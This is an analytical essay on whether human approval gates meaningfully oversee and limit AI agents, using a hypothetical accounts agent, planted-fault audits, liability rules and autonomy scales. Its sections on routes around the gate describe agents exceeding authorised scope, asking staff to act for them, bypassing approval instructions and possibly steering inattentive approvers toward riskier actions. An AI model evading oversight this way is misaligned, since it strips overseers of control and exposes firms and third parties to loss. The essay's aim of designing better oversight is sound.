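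The "may" matters because, as with the 97 per cent approval rate in Claude Code, a good agent could produce the same figure. Let *h* be the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the share of those that reviewers refuse, and *f* the share of harmless requests that they refuse by mistake. The override rate is then *h* × *c* + (1 − *h*) × *f*. An inspector who knows only the result cannot work out *c*, which is the number that matters. Two invented offices make the problem plain:

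| | Good agent, careful clerks | Bad agent, idle clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Requests a day | 400 | 400 |
| Harmful requests | 2 | 20 |
| Refused | 2 | 2 |
| Override rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Harmful actions that go through | 0 | 18 |

A company can also raise its refusal rate by having clerks refuse a few harmless requests, which the agent then submits again. An honest firm that improves its agent will see its rate fall and may look worse for it. The rate is still worth collecting, because a regulator can investigate sudden changes. If it drops from 3 per cent to 0.2 per cent in the week the company halves its review staff, the cause is probably less careful review rather than a better agent.

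A very short response time is good evidence that someone did not read what they approved, but a long one is not good evidence that they did. A clerk who approved a two-page letter in two seconds did not read it, but one who took two minutes may have been on the phone. Hossain and colleagues found that their volunteers did not do best on the screen that took them longest.

The variation in one person's approval times is probably more informative than the average. A clerk who examines requests will usually take longer over a payment to a new account than over the paper supplier's tenth invoice of the month. If she takes the same time over both, she is probably missing the difference between them. A company could disable the "approve" button for the first thirty seconds, but the times would then cluster just above thirty seconds, and an inspector would notice.

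If nine clerks approve everything and the tenth rings suppliers, a search for outliers will flag the tenth, the only one who is checking. IMDA also suggests requiring people to write a reason before they decide on a high-risk action. This slows them down, but a clerk can paste the same reason into every request or have another AI model write it, so an inspector should look for repeated wording.

Under the framework, the software should refuse an action that needs approval if the approval system fails or no supervisor is reachable. This practice is unusually easy to verify. An inspector can ask the company to switch off the approval service for ten minutes and submit a test payment. If the payment goes through, the software can act without approval.

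Both measurements also involve monitoring employees. In Germany, for example, works councils have a say over technical systems that monitor staff behaviour or performance. A firm may therefore need months of negotiation before it can lawfully produce the figures a regulator wants, and the regulator should not treat that delay as concealment.

### Planted faults

Seeded cases are requests with a known fault, mixed in with real ones. Airports do this with X-ray machines. The software inserts a picture of a weapon into the image of a real bag and notifies the screener afterwards that it was a test. Anthropic used the same idea once per session when it tested its hired testers.

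The accounts team might receive a forged invoice with a new account number, a payment demand to a customer who has already paid, and a request to delete a file that has no backup. The software cancels each planted action whatever the clerk decides, so a mistake does no harm. In the two offices above, the careful clerks would catch nearly all of 20 planted faults and the idle ones about two.

If the wholesale company's clerks catch 12 of 20 faults, their estimated detection rate is 60 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 per cent. The clerks may miss nearly two faults in three, or fewer than one in five. By the usual convention, the lower limit is the rate at which they would have a 2.5 per cent chance of catching 12 or more, and the upper limit is the rate at which they would have a 2.5 per cent chance of catching 12 or fewer. With 60 catches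 out of 100, the range narrows to between 50 and 70 per cent.

If a law required clerks to catch at least 16 out of 20, those who catch 80 per cent on average would fail 37 per cent of the time, while those who catch 60 per cent would pass about 5 per cent of the time. A single small test is therefore a poor basis for a fine. Results added up over a year, or across several offices of one company, would be a much better basis.

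The detection rate also gives an estimate of how many harmful requests the clerks approved. If they refused 24 real harmful requests in the same month, a 60 per cent detection rate implies that there were about 40 and that they approved about 16. At the ends of the range, the estimate is 6 or 43 approved. The estimate assumes that planted faults are as hard to spot as real ones, which is the weakest point of the method.

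A company that wants a good score can plant obvious faults, warn the staff, or send the tests to its best clerk. It can also repeat the test and report the best result. Clerks who catch 60 per cent of faults have about a 41 per cent chance of catching at least 16 out of 20 at least once in ten tests. The regulator should therefore supply the faults or draw them from a collection that changes as fraud changes, and the company should have to register each test before it starts.

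The number of planted faults can also distort the result. In a 2005 laboratory study of visual search, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Planting twenty faults in a single morning would make the clerks catch more than they normally do, whereas spreading them over a month's 8,000 requests would hardly change how often the clerks expect a fault.

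Honest firms will find it hard to write realistic faults, since each one needs an answer that nobody could reasonably dispute. Very small firms have a worse problem, because the owner would be reviewing faults they had planted themselves. The agent's supplier would have to plant them instead, but it also has an interest in a good score.

### Workload limits and audits

American laboratories that read cervical smears have worked under a combination of these controls for decades. Federal rules let one person examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, and a supervisor sets each reader's own limit based on performance. The laboratory must re-examine at least a tenth of the cases read as negative, and each reader takes a yearly test, normally of ten slides, with a pass mark of 90 per cent. Reading smears resembles approving agent actions because nearly every slide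 is normal and missing an abnormal one can cause serious harm.

A workload limit lets an inspector confirm that careful review was at least possible. But approvals vary more than slides do. A company could count a list of fifty payments as one approval, so the limit has to count each line on a list and give a letter more weight than a line. A daily limit set for ordinary days would also delay honest firms' payments to suppliers on the last working day of the month, when 100 payments a day might become 300. A weekly limit with a somewhat higher daily maximum would fit better.

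Unlike the other measures, an audit can find out whether approved actions were right. The auditor can call suppliers to confirm their account numbers and check demand letters against the ledger. But random samples often miss rare faults. If a month's 8,000 requests included 28 harmful actions that were approved, a random sample of 100 would contain none of them about 70 per cent of the time. Auditors should therefore check more of the payments to new accounts, the fastest approvals and the approvals made in the last hour of the day. They also know how each case turned out, which the clerk did not, so a firm may fairly object that a fault obvious to the auditor was not obvious when the clerk approved the action.

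Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to publish an independent bias audit, with discouraging results. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in a 2024 study and found 18 audit reports. The requirement covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs qualify. A missing report therefore does not prove a violation. A duty to audit approvals should depend on a fact that the firm can't reinterpret, such as whether an agent holds a credential that lets it move money.

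### Proof before the system goes into use

All these checks come after a company has put its agent to work. Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that this is too late. He compared 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms with research on how people use algorithmic advice, and found that people are largely unable to do what the policies expect. More seriously, he argued that by promising a human safeguard, the policies make flawed systems look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. For example, an agency can defend a risk score it could not otherwise justify by saying that an official always makes the final decision.

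Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and show evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the system only after democratic approval.

A regulator could require the wholesale company to show, before its agent could pay anyone, that its clerks catch more than half of planted faults. By the calculation above, catching 15 out of 20 would be enough, because it would put the bottom of the range for their catch rate at 51 per cent. The clerks caught 12, so they would not meet the requirement.

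Other scholars accept much of Green's evidence but draw different conclusions. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023), also starts from the finding that overseers are unreliable, because they may lack competence or have bad incentives. He would build that distrust into the rules, for example by requiring group decisions, limiting overseers' terms and making them give reasons. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that lawmakers put people into automated processes for many reasons besides catching errors. A person can slow a process down, or give the people it affects a human to deal with. A test with planted faults doesn't measure these benefits, so a failed test does not prove that the person is useless. Crootof, Kaminski and Price too want lawmakers to be clear about what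 the person is for.

Another fair objection is that clerks who pay invoices by hand also miss forged ones and have never had to prove their detection rate. This suggests that the standard should be the company's own record before it used the agent. But it doesn't justify approval that does nothing. An agent can make a hundred payments in the time a clerk makes one, so the same miss rate produces far more losses.

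For agents, the proof before use that Green proposes should expire, as a vehicle inspection does. Clerks who pass a trial in January are new to the task and know that it is important, so they may check more carefully than they will in June. By then the company may also have replaced the model behind the agent. The proof should expire early if the company changes the model or gives the agent a new tool.

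### Who answers for a bad approval

If a clerk approves a demand for a debt that the customer has already paid, the customer can normally hold the company responsible, because employers are generally liable for their staff's carelessness at work. In many countries, employment law protects the clerk from having to compensate the company for a slight mistake, but it gives her less protection from being reprimanded or losing her job.

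In a 2019 article, Madeleine Clare Elish named this problem the "moral crumple zone", meaning a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the system and the organisation behind it. Elish's cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 loss of Air France flight 447, where much of the blame fell on the plant's operators and the plane's pilots.

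An approval log can make it too easy to blame the approver, because it ties a named person to the exact action that went wrong. The log should therefore also record how many requests she handled that day, which documents she could open and whether a manager had overruled her earlier refusals. An inspector could then tell whether she was careless or her employer had made careful review impossible.

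The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* (2026) reports that, under the October guidelines from Singapore's financial regulator, MAS, a bank remains accountable for the AI in its services even if another company built it. The bank's inventory of AI systems must also name the accountable people. Ravi Menon, who used to head MAS, said in November that users can delegate execution to an agent but not ownership of the outcome, according to The Business Times' *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (2026).

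This is less conclusive than it appears when the agent belongs to a bank's customer. MAS's current head, Chia Der Jiun, asked who is responsible if such agents "transact incorrectly or beyond their instruction". In The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details*, he says a bank today cannot tell whether an agent is acting within the customer's instructions. MAS plans a "know your agent" protocol that would give banks that information, including whom the agent represents and what authority it has.

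Suppliers are the other gap. The Global Financial Markets Association, which represents large banks and other financial firms, told the FSB that its members often can't see inside the AI systems they buy and may lack the bargaining power to demand better terms (GFMA, 2026). A wholesale company has even less bargaining power. If the supplier's approval screen showed €420 for a €42,000 payment, neither the clerk nor her employer could have known.

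A workable rule would make the company liable to outsiders whether or not anyone approved the action, and let it recover the loss from the supplier if the approval screen showed wrong information. The clerk who approved the action should be personally liable only if the approval was deliberately wrong or grossly careless. The company should not be able to cite the approval in its own defence unless it can show that its clerks had the time and documents they needed to refuse, and that they catch errors planted to test them. Without this condition, a company could protect itself from liability by having a junior employee approve everything.

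### What the checking costs

The finance industry group GFMA asked the FSB in July 2026 to avoid wording that could require human oversight "in all circumstances or for all use cases". For low-risk work, it prefers automated controls, alerts and independent testing to manual steps that are "not value-adding". It also wants firms to decide which uses are material.

In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion article in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB cites a finding by the consultancy McKinsey about a bank's AI customer-service agent. Human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the agent's variable running costs, and tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for a model's work, made up 20 to 25 per cent. On those figures, oversight cost roughly three to four times as much as the model.

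The article doesn't explain what McKinsey counted as oversight, which could include staff who take over difficult conversations as well as staff who approve actions. The amount spent on oversight also can't be worked out from its share of the total alone. If a case costs €0.25 in tokens and €0.75 in staff time, oversight is 75 per cent of the total, but the bank may still save several euros per case compared with having an employee do all the work. The share will tend to rise as models get cheaper, even if the cost of oversight stays the same. But a company that removes most of its clerks and then hires reviewers to read everything gains little. Pan warns that requiring human approval too broadly can undermine the savings expected from automation, and he wants the level of oversight to depend on the risk.

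For the accounts agent, the sorted arrangement that took 217 minutes of review a day would cost about €2,170 a month at €30 an hour. Planting twenty faults a month, with fifteen minutes to write each and three to review it, would add €180, or about 8 per cent. Together, the review and the planted faults would pay for themselves if they stopped one mistaken payment of €42,000 every eighteen months. A company that expects fewer such mistakes would have reason to spend less.

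That calculation leaves out the customer who receives the wrong demand and the carpenter who is paid late, because their losses don't appear in the company's accounts. A law that requires the company to pay for review makes it take those losses into account. For actions that can hurt only the company, the industry's objection should mostly prevail.

GFMA, an industry body, also wants oversight judged by whether it is "effective in practice", not by whether a review step formally exists, and Pan wants banks to gather evidence on where human intervention catches material problems. Both require something like planted faults. If a bank shows that a checkpoint catches nothing, it has a good case for dropping it, but for high-impact actions it should first have to show that the replacement catches more of the same faults. Pan adds that some checkpoints may have to stay for accountability even if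 reviewers rarely intervene, and that the bank should then be able to explain which risk they control.

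## Whether approval gates limit an agent's autonomy

Suppose the wholesale company passes every check a regulator can devise. Its clerks catch the planted faults, and its log matches the bank's statements. Its lawyers could then argue that an agent that needs a person's consent for every high-impact action is a tool, and that the law may treat it as one. If the law uses approval to classify whole systems, that argument would exempt the accounts agent from the restrictions on autonomous systems.

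There is a good case that approval gates limit an agent's autonomy. People worry about an agent's independence mainly because of the damage it could do. If a person has to consent to each action that could do serious damage, an identifiable employee has decided on it and can explain why. Without asking, the agent mostly looks things up, sorts and drafts, as ordinary office software already does without anyone's consent.

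The argument needs five premises:

1. Every route to a high-impact effect passes the gate.
2. The rule classifies actions correctly.
3. The person decides independently.
4. The actions outside the gate do not add up to a high impact.
5. The gate stays on while the agent is in use.

If all five are true, no high-impact effect occurs without a person's independent consent, but it doesn't follow that the agent is a tool. A purchasing clerk may need the director's signature for orders above €10,000, yet few people would call her the director's tool, because she chooses the suppliers, writes the orders and decides what to show the director.

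### Autonomy and action space

The lawyers treat what an agent can do and how independently it does it as one property. IMDA separates an agent's action space (what it can do) from its autonomy (the degree to which it can decide how to pursue a goal). Autonomy depends on the agent's instructions and on how much people are involved.

IMDA illustrates the difference with software engineering agents. An agent that may read any file to diagnose a fault, but can't change anything, has a small action space and a good deal of autonomy. An agent that can browse the web and modify files, but needs approval at each step, has a large action space and little autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), the Knight Institute essay from which IMDA took its levels of human involvement, makes nearly the same distinction but calls the action space "agency". Its example of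 high autonomy with little agency is an agent that has only a calculator but runs in the background all day without supervision.

An approval gate limits an agent's autonomy under IMDA's definition because it adds human involvement. Under the narrow list, it does this forty times a day for the accounts agent. The gate does not change the agent's action space, so if the gate fails, the possible loss depends on the agent's credential. The finance director's credential puts the whole account at risk, while a credential for payments up to €5,000 limits the loss to that amount per payment.

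Researchers have long scored autonomy function by function. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graduated scales back to Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels for the remote control of undersea equipment. In the version published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, a computer that acts only if a person approves is at level five, and one that ignores people altogether is at level ten. On that scale, the accounts agent is at level five for a €12,000 payment and much higher for a €4,200 one, a difference that a single rating for the whole agent would hide.

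### Where an approver stands on the scale

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. They name their five levels after the user's role. Applied to the accounts agent, with a clerk as the user, the levels look like this:

| Level | The clerk's role | How the accounts agent would work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The clerk pays the invoices, and the agent looks up an order when she asks |
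| 2 | Collaborator | They divide the invoices between them, and she can take over the agent's share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent runs the payments and asks her which suppliers matter most; she can request changes but may have no way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent runs everything and stops only for a failure, a missing password or a listed action |
| 5 | Observer | The agent never stops; she can read its log and use an emergency switch |

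An agent that needs human approval only for critical steps still has the second-highest level of autonomy.

The levels also show why approval works badly as a classification test. According to Feng and colleagues, agents at the lower levels also stop for consequential actions, and they involve the user in other ways too. "Needs approval for high-impact actions" can therefore be true at every level except the fifth. A law that used those words would put an assistant that looks up orders in the same class as an agent that runs the department. It could also reclassify a level-five agent after its maker added one approval button. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about corporate safety frameworks. A level-four agent that can earn money by itself after a simple user approval poses risks similar to those of a level-five agent that needs no approval.

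A statute that copied the essay's levels would have to specify that the approver is a person, because the essay's "user" may be another AI agent and a level-four agent might otherwise have no human approver. It also matters to drafters that the essay recommends level four for work with many lower-stakes decisions, where mistakes pose no significant risk, and level one for high-stakes work that needs expertise.

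Other scales use the same words for different things. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several scales, reproduces one from 2023 by Morris and colleagues in which "consultant" is level two and describes an AI that acts only when a person invokes it. In Feng and colleagues' scale, the consultant is the human, at level three, and the agent leads. Morris and colleagues' lowest level is "tool", where a person fully controls the task and hands the AI only the mundane parts. Another scale in the compendium bases its first levels on how many tasks a system can do, with one for "restricted autonomy" and several for "partial autonomy", which is closer to measuring action space. A statute that mentions "level four" without defining it would leave room for dispute about which scale applies.

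Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates instead of a yes-or-no test. A developer would give an independent body a working agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent operates at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The body would test the agent and certify its maximum level for that model, set of tools and environment. Adding a tool that can change a database, for example, could invalidate the certificate. An advantage for legislatures is that an approval button wouldn't count as proof that an agent's autonomy is limited.

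An agent's autonomy is difficult to measure. Feng and colleagues suggest running the agent on test tasks without help, then adding human involvement in steps until its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. The less help it needs, the higher its autonomy level. Under the narrow list, the accounts agent takes 1,960 of its 2,000 daily actions, or 98 per cent, without anyone's approval. If the testers counted actions and set the threshold at 95 per cent, the agent would pass without any help and rank as fully autonomous, despite its approval gate. If they tested only payments above €10,000, it would complete none without a person. Because the result depends on the test tasks, the certifying body would have to choose them without the developer's involvement.

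### Routes around the gate

Agents acted outside their authorised scope in several incidents in 2026, so a legislature that requires approval gates can't assume agents have no way around them.

The premise is also hard to prove, since a single exception disproves it. An inspector can check it more easily by starting with the systems the agent could affect. The company would list every credential the agent holds, and the inspector would check whether each system those credentials open refuses high-impact requests that lack proof of approval. In a case study of the assistant platform OpenClaw, IMDA recommends enforcing approval in the system where possible, because a model may bypass or "forget" an instruction to ask first. It also tells organisations to attempt forbidden actions before launch to confirm that the restrictions work.

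The inventory is harder to keep complete when an agent starts other agents. IMDA notes that today's login systems handle such chains of delegation poorly, and it recommends that an agent's authority generally be non-transferable. Otherwise, a helper agent might hold a credential that nobody listed.

An agent can get around an approval gate by asking a person to act for it. An accounts agent, for example, can email an employee and ask her to make a payment by hand. If she uses her own credential, the bank's records show an ordinary payment by an employee. The company could say that a person decided, and in a sense she did, but she may have assumed that accounts had already checked the invoice. An approval law should treat a payment that the agent requested as the agent's payment, and the company can help by marking such requests as coming from software.

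### Who sorts the actions

Any list of high-impact actions will miss some, as the cases of split payments and mass mailings showed. The agent may also decide for itself which actions are consequential enough to ask about, in which case the limit on its autonomy depends on its own judgement. Feng and colleagues list this among the open problems of level four, since an agent instructed to seek approval before consequential actions may still fail to recognise one.

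A fixed rule in separate software avoids this. The TrustX framework describes the level-four user as giving approval in "specified risk scenarios", which implies that someone specified them beforehand. IMDA adds a useful trigger that needs no list of dangerous actions, which is unusual behaviour. Its example is an agent that picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. The same rule for payments would stop an agent from paying €42,000 on a misread €420.00 invoice if the supplier's bills are normally a few hundred euros. The rule would miss a forged invoice for the usual amount, so it can add to a list of dangerous actions but can't replace one.

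### Whose decision it is

People often approve requests without examining them, and experiments with planted faults have measured how often this happens. Even a careful approver has less control than the word "decision" suggests.

An approver can refuse a proposal, but the agent chooses what to propose. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that writes a research report. At level three, it might ask the user what she wants from the report. At level four, it has already chosen a casual document with bullet points and asks her to confirm. If she refuses, it offers other formats of its own choosing. The accounts agent might propose a €12,000 payment to a machinery firm, and a clerk might approve it after checking every detail. Her screen would not show that the company is short of cash this week and that the carpenter's €9,000 will now wait. To decide independently, the clerk would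 need to know what the agent did not propose.

The agent also chooses the order and timing of its requests. Feng and colleagues raise as an open question whether a misaligned agent, one with aims contrary to its user's, could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. They offer no evidence that this has happened. The possibility is still a reason to show approvers how a request compares with those of previous months, because a single request would not reveal a gradual increase in risk.

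An adviser writing on Mondaq, a site that publishes articles by professional firms, makes a more radical objection. He used to recommend a human in the loop and a kill switch for every agent. He now thinks people can't oversee the most advanced agents, because these agents are opaque and fast, handle large volumes of data and deal with other companies' agents. He thinks only another machine can monitor such an agent, and that people should supervise that machine. He concedes that most of the monitoring technology is at least a year away.

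His argument depends on how complex an action is as well as how consequential. Orchestrating payments across many connected systems may well be beyond a clerk, but she can check a single payment to one supplier, however large, against an order and with a phone call. The objection therefore refutes the premise for some agents but not for others. A law could account for this by not recognising an approval if the deployer can't explain what the approver was supposed to check.

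### What the ungated actions add up to

Earlier cases showed how an agent can reach a forbidden result through permitted steps. Ungated actions can also add up without any fault or attack, because the agent makes the same kind of choice many times.

Suppose the accounts agent decides each morning which invoices to pay first. It makes 88 payments below €10,000 a day, and paying one supplier a day before another matters little. But over 250 working days it makes 22,000 such payments, and if it has learned that large suppliers complain more, the carpenter and other small firms may wait longest all year. If the finance director had decided to pay small firms last, people would have called it a company policy. Here no person chose it, and no single action was serious enough to need approval.

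The effect can also extend across companies. IMDA warns that pricing agents at different firms could observe one another's prices and converge on higher ones without being told to collude. Each change might be a few cents, and a manager who approved every one would not see the pattern. Artzt and deVadoss describe a related problem, in which one agent treats another's error as fact, leading to an irreversible action before anyone has reviewed the whole chain. They want the scope of each system's authority defined in advance.

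This is the only one of the five premises that better gates cannot fix, because the harm comes from actions that the rule deliberately leaves out. The company needs a periodic review of totals and patterns, such as the average delay in paying small suppliers.

### Whether the gate stays on

Many users of coding agents switch permission requests off or write rules that bypass them, as Anthropic's figures for Claude Code showed. Some carefully designed products offer similar options. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's case studies, requires approval by default for edits, shell commands and network requests. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, but approval for a shell command is permanent for that project or command. To prevent fatigue, Tencent also lets users and organisations choose more permissive settings for low-risk projects. CodeBuddy still requires fresh approval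 when a command looks suspicious, even if the user has allowed that kind of command before.

Some deployers expect to remove human checks as agents improve. Stability Solutions, which builds blockchain infrastructure, has employees vet what outsiders write to its public-facing agent before the agent receives it. According to IMDA, the company expects this control to become unnecessary in time. Removing such checks may be sensible engineering, but it causes a problem for a law that classifies a system only once. If an agent is classified as a tool because it has an approval gate, a customer may later turn the gate off, and the agent's maker may not know.

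A statute could handle this by classifying the agent based on how the deployer runs it and requiring a new assessment whenever someone relaxes a gate on a listed action. The duty would have to fall on the deployer, since the maker doesn't control the settings.

### Five good premises and a poor result

Each premise might look fairly safe, and the argument could still fail often. Suppose that the accounts agent attempts two harmful actions a day, and that the gate is on for 95 per cent of them. Of those, 98 per cent take a route that passes the gate. The rule sends 75 per cent of the remainder to a person, and she refuses 90 per cent of what she sees. The share that the gate stops is

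0.95 × 0.98 × 0.75 × 0.90 ≈ 0.63

More than a third of the harmful actions go through, or about three every four days. All of these figures are invented, and the 75 and 90 per cent were assumed earlier for the narrow list. Each percentage applies only to the actions left after the previous step, so multiplying the percentages doesn't require the failures to be independent. These figures exclude harm from actions that nobody meant to gate.

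By this calculation, improving the rule would help more than improving the reviewer. Raising the reviewer's rate from 90 to 100 per cent would stop 70 per cent of harmful actions. Raising the rule's share from 75 to 95 per cent, with the reviewer still at 90, would stop about 80 per cent.

### What a gate does bound

Even if the reviewer is careless, high-impact actions that need her approval can't happen faster than she can approve them. If *n* reviewers each work for *h* hours and spend *t* hours on each request, they can approve at most *n* × *h* / *t* actions. One reviewer who spends three minutes on each request can approve 160 in eight hours. At five seconds each, she can approve 5,760.

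On an ordinary day, the accounts agent sends her forty requests, so neither limit matters unless the agent goes wrong. Suppose a fault makes it request mistaken payments of €42,000 one after another. A clerk who took three minutes over each and noticed nothing would release about €6.7 million by the end of the day. Without a gate, the software could send the same 160 payments in minutes, before anyone at the company had looked at the bank balance. The gate gives the company more time to discover the fault, perhaps through a phone call from a puzzled supplier.

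A clerk who spends five seconds on each request barely limits the agent, because she could approve all 2,000 of its daily actions in less than three hours. With a button that approves fifty requests at once, she could approve 288,000 a day. Her approval sets no limit if the software lets a request through when nobody has answered in time, or if a classifier approves in her place. It also doesn't limit ungated actions, which the agent can take as fast as the connected systems allow.

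Software that stops the agent after 160 large payments in a day would set the same ceiling as a human approver. It would cost almost nothing, and it would avoid the risk that a tired approver works faster and lets more payments through. A person adds the ability to tell good payments from bad ones. If she isn't doing that, the company is paying her wages for protection the software could provide.

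### The case for restricting autonomy itself

Some writers would restrict autonomy directly. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that risks to people grow as a user cedes more control. They compare the values at stake, such as safety, privacy and accuracy, across five levels of agent, defined by what the model controls in the program. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. At higher levels it picks a tool, and higher still it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the top level, it creates and runs new code.

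"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed" argues against building agents that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints". Below that level of autonomy, developers control the code an agent can reach and can block dangerous connections in advance. An agent that writes its own programs can create breaches that its developers did not foresee. The paper favors semi-autonomous systems, which keep some human control, and calls for reliable ways for people to override an agent.

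Under this definition, an agent's level of autonomy does not depend on whether its actions need approval. The accounts agent, with its fixed set of tools, is one level below full autonomy with or without a gate. If the company gives it a command line and no limits on what it may run, it becomes fully autonomous, even if a clerk still approves every large payment. The paper thus identifies the weak point in the tool argument. When an agent can create new routes, nobody can list them all and confirm that each passes through the gate.

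"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" draws on research, product marketing, industry surveys and news reports. It does not measure how often agents at each level of autonomy cause harm, so its evidence is less conclusive than its title. Some of its examples also concern the actions available to an agent more than its autonomy. An agent with access to a bank account could drain it, for instance, but a narrower permission would prevent that at any level of autonomy. The paper's best historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 approaching Soviet missiles. People averted disaster by comparing different warning systems, which is more than approving what one system showed them.

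The paper argues that people should keep some control even over artificial general intelligence (AGI), in response to the views that fully autonomous systems would help science understand intelligence and that AGI could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. It also argues against treating all kinds of agent alike, because doing so obscures which ones are dangerous.

In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, last revised in 2025), Anthony Aguirre opposes AI systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. He doesn't object to autonomy alone, and he counts a bot that bids in auctions among the least problematic systems. In his view, systems that combine two of the three properties have wider uses and higher risk. The accounts agent arguably has two, since it runs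 on a general language model and works mostly by itself, though at a narrow job.

Aguirre wants AI to remain a tool. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep The Future Human*, he asks for "meaningful and guaranteed human control", in which people are centrally involved in what the system does and do not delegate key decisions to it. Where a system is autonomous, he wants guarantees that limit its scope of action. By a guarantee he means a numerical probability that something will happen and a reason to believe that figure, as engineers supply for aircraft parts. He hopes developers will eventually be able to prove mathematically that, for example, a person can always shut a system down, but today they can prove only simple properties of short programs.

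An approval gate falls short of both demands. The accounts agent decides whom to pay first, which may be a key decision. As for the number, the hypothetical office above lets through about three harmful actions every four days, and even planting faults to test its clerks would give only a rough estimate of their detection rate. Aguirre's standard is very strict, and few human offices would meet it, but it puts the burden on the party that calls its system a tool, as a classification test should.

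His policies mostly concern the most powerful AI. Keep The Future Human, the essay's website, proposes tracking the computing power that companies use, capping it by law, and making developers of highly autonomous, general systems strictly liable, so that they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. None of this would affect a wholesaler's approval screen, except that strict liability would make the gate irrelevant as a defence. The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* is closer to the wholesaler's situation. It accepts delegation as long as people choose whether and how to delegate, and it wants them to have the authority and capacity to "understand, guide, proscribe, and override AI systems". A gate lets people override a system at certain moments, but understanding, guiding and proscribing require more than a gate.

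### The case for approval at chosen points

IMDA makes the most developed case for requiring approval only at selected checkpoints. It argues that constant human oversight of every agent workflow becomes impractical at scale, so organisations should decide how much autonomy to allow for each use and where to require approval. This keeps people accountable while leaving the agent useful. Feng and colleagues also treat autonomy as a design choice, which developers can make independently of how capable the agent is. They add that human involvement can make results worse when the information is too complex for the user to follow.

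IMDA does not claim that approval is enough by itself. It also wants organisations to train approvers, audit their decisions, monitor the agent automatically and limit its permissions. Its case study of X0PA, a recruitment software company, shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. X0PA keeps human checkpoints at shortlisting and final selection, so that recruiters make the consequential decisions and can override the agent's recommendations. But if 400 people apply and a recruiter examines only the ten whom the agent ranks highest, the agent's ranking has in effect rejected the other 390. A checkpoint on rejections would cover them, but recruiters would have far more to read.

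The two camps disagree less about the accounts agent than their slogans suggest. Mitchell and colleagues would presumably accept it as semi-autonomous, and IMDA would not let it run on approvals alone. The camps mainly disagree about agents that can invent new ways of acting, or that understand a situation better than their approvers do. Approval at chosen points fails for those agents because nobody can choose the points reliably, as someone can for an agent with four kinds of action and a short list of credentials.

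Agents at the private banking subsidiary of OCBC, a Singaporean bank, show what a tool might look like in practice. They read customers' tax submissions and company reports and draft a memo on the source of each customer's wealth. According to IMDA, they work only when a predefined workflow triggers them, perform narrow tasks, and have no authority to make decisions. People check the extracted data partway through and approve the memo at the end. Even with forty approvals a day, the accounts agent has far more freedom than these agents.

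### Permissions, bans and caps

Other controls can do some of the work that the tool argument assigns to approval. Each removes the need for a different premise.

| Control | Example for the accounts agent | Premise it makes unnecessary | What it still depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | A clerk approves payments above €10,000 | None | All five |
| Narrower permissions | The bank accepts the agent's credential only for accounts on file | Every route passes the gate | No other credential opens the same account |
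| A ban | Only staff may change suppliers' bank details | The person decides independently | A correct description of the banned action, and enforcement on every route |
| A cap on rate or value | The bank stops the agent's payments at a daily total | Ungated actions do not add up | A counter that covers every route and counts the right thing |

**Narrower permissions** limit what an agent can do. A bank that refuses payments to accounts not on file will block them regardless of which program sent the request or whether it passed the company's gate. IMDA recommends such fixed limits over instructions to the model, and it advises that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. It also describes how the drug company MSD, by default, prevents agents in bought-in software from acting outside that software. Narrower permissions also make an agent less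 useful. If the agent could not pay more than €10,000, staff would have to make twelve payments a day by hand, which would take two hours at ten minutes each. Reviewing the agent's version takes 36 minutes.

**Bans** forbid an action even with human approval, as with the security settings that Dayos's agent may not change. They therefore don't depend on an approver's independent judgment. A ban must still correctly describe what it forbids, and it can do harm in an emergency, for instance if the only employee who can change a setting is on a plane. It also doesn't stop the agent from asking an employee to make the change, so staff need to check such requests as they would a stranger's.

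A **cap** on total value limits the harm that many small actions can add up to. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses one for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a credential that fixes which employee records the agent may use and the most it may transfer, which is the total of base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware checks each action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. If salaries came to €200,000 and the margin was 5 per cent, the agent could not send more than €210,000, however many small mistakes it made. The cap alone would not detect a €3,000 payment to the wrong person within that total. Because a cap counts every payment, it also reduces the need to classify them. It does not limit harms that cannot be added up, such as one false report to a credit agency.

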